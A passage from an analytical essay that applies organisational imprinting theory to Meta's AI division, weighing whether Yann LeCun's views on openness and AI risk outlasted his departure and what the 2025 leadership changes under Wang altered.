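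Zuckerberg's own views have also persisted, but that doesn't count as imprinting yet, because he still controls Meta and that is enough to explain it. We would have to see what the company does after he leaves to know whether he has imprinted it.

### Was 2025 a new sensitive period?

For Meta's AI division, 2025 looks like what Marquis and Tilcsik call a sensitive period. Llama 4's failure had discredited the old leadership, and Zuckerberg put outsiders in charge. People who arrive at such a time can set habits that are hard to change later, such as what the company tests and who has to approve a release. Wang and Summer Yue now have written authority over both.

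The change was smaller for the company as a whole. Hannan and colleagues cite an older list of the core features of an organisation that are hardest to alter: mission, form of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. In 2025 Zuckerberg still held a majority of the votes, and Meta still made its money from advertising. Language models had already been its main AI priority since 2023. For LeCun, 2023 may have mattered as much as 2025. Meta was then building up GenAI as a separate group with its own managers, so it inherited little from FAIR.

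In 2025 Meta changed who FAIR reports to and ended the lab's sole control over what it publishes, but FAIR still releases research and code. De Cuyper and colleagues' term "sedimented imprint", which suggests newer layers on top of an older one, therefore describes FAIR fairly well, whereas "overwritten" would be too strong. The older practices are easiest to see in fields such as image analysis, where Meta has little reason to replace them.

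We can't yet tell whether Wang's team has left its own imprint on Meta. An imprint has to outlast the conditions that produced it, and those conditions still hold. Wang runs the division, the market rewards better language models, and California's law requires a safety framework. It would be easier to tell if Wang left, or if Meta fell behind again and careful testing began to delay its launches. If Meta then kept the tests for loss of control even though no law required them, that would be good evidence that the people who arrived in 2025 had changed the organisation.

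### The best case for LeCun, and its limits

Facebook also consulted Yoshua Bengio in 2013. If Bengio had taken the job and still come to the view of AI's danger that he holds now, Meta's most famous scientist would have signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, two months before the company released Llama 2. This would very likely have made a difference, because senators and journalists would have quoted him against his employer, and Meta would have found it harder to present fear of AI as a misunderstanding. LeCun says he pushed for the open release of Llama 2, and Bengio might well have opposed it.

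LeCun could therefore have had a lasting effect even if nobody at Meta still agrees with him. Meta can't take back Llama 2's weights, the California bill was vetoed, and companies and researchers have built on the models Meta gave away. These results of particular decisions would remain even if Meta's culture had completely changed, so they differ from imprinting. They may also matter more to the rest of the world than anything Meta's staff now believe.

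There is also a case for imprinting in the narrower sense. Zuckerberg has kept much of LeCun's position on regulation, though he doesn't share LeCun's belief that superintelligence is remote. If Meta had rethought the question from scratch in 2025, it might have reached a different policy. Keeping much of the old conclusion on a new premise is what we would expect from an imprint. LeCun had spent years giving Zuckerberg and his executives language for defending openness, and people often go on using familiar arguments after their reasons for them have changed.

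But Zuckerberg could have taken those arguments from other people or thought of them himself. LeCun claims credit for open publication at FAIR and for pushing Meta to release Llama 2, but both suited the company anyway.

The disagreements between LeCun and Zuckerberg are better evidence of LeCun's influence. They disagreed about whether to stake the company on language models, how much computing power to give long-term research and who should direct the researchers. Zuckerberg got his way each time. They never openly disagreed about existential risk while LeCun was at Meta, so his influence on that subject was never tested in the same way. When Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that AI might put humanity in peril, LeCun had been gone for seven months, and nothing suggests that his old position held Zuckerberg back.

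I think this makes a strong imprint on the company's view of risk unlikely, though not impossible. The case for an imprint on FAIR is stronger because LeCun had real authority there, used it early and left practices visible in the lab's work. But those practices mainly concern openness, and they don't show that he passed on his confidence that people will keep control of superintelligent machines.

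### Several causes and only one Meta

Too much changed in too short a time for this case to give a precise answer. Within about a year of June 2025, Meta hired Wang and his colleagues, reorganised its labs, lost LeCun, began to sell more advanced AI and came under new laws. AI systems also became much more capable, which could have alarmed Zuckerberg whoever was working for him. If the effects simply add up, then

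total change = LeCun's exit + new hires + market position + law + better AI

We can see only the overall change in how seriously Meta takes the danger, not how much each cause contributed. LeCun's exit could account for most of that change or none of it. The causes may also have depended on each other. Wang might have had much less influence without a law that required a framework, and the law might have produced a thinner framework without Wang.

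The order of events rules out a few explanations. For example, LeCun's exit can't have caused Meta's first retreat from openness, which came earlier. Meta's rivals were already testing for dangerous autonomy, so Meta would probably have added such tests eventually, whoever ran its labs, but that doesn't show how good its tests would have been.

Following the researchers who trained under LeCun at FAIR would be more useful than following the company. They now work in many places, and a study could test whether they are more skeptical about existential risk than colleagues who do the same jobs at the same firms but never worked for him. If they are, he either changed their minds or attracted people who already agreed with him. Comparing those who joined FAIR before January 2018, when he was choosing the staff, with those who joined later would help distinguish these explanations, especially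 if their earlier writings showed what they believed when they arrived.
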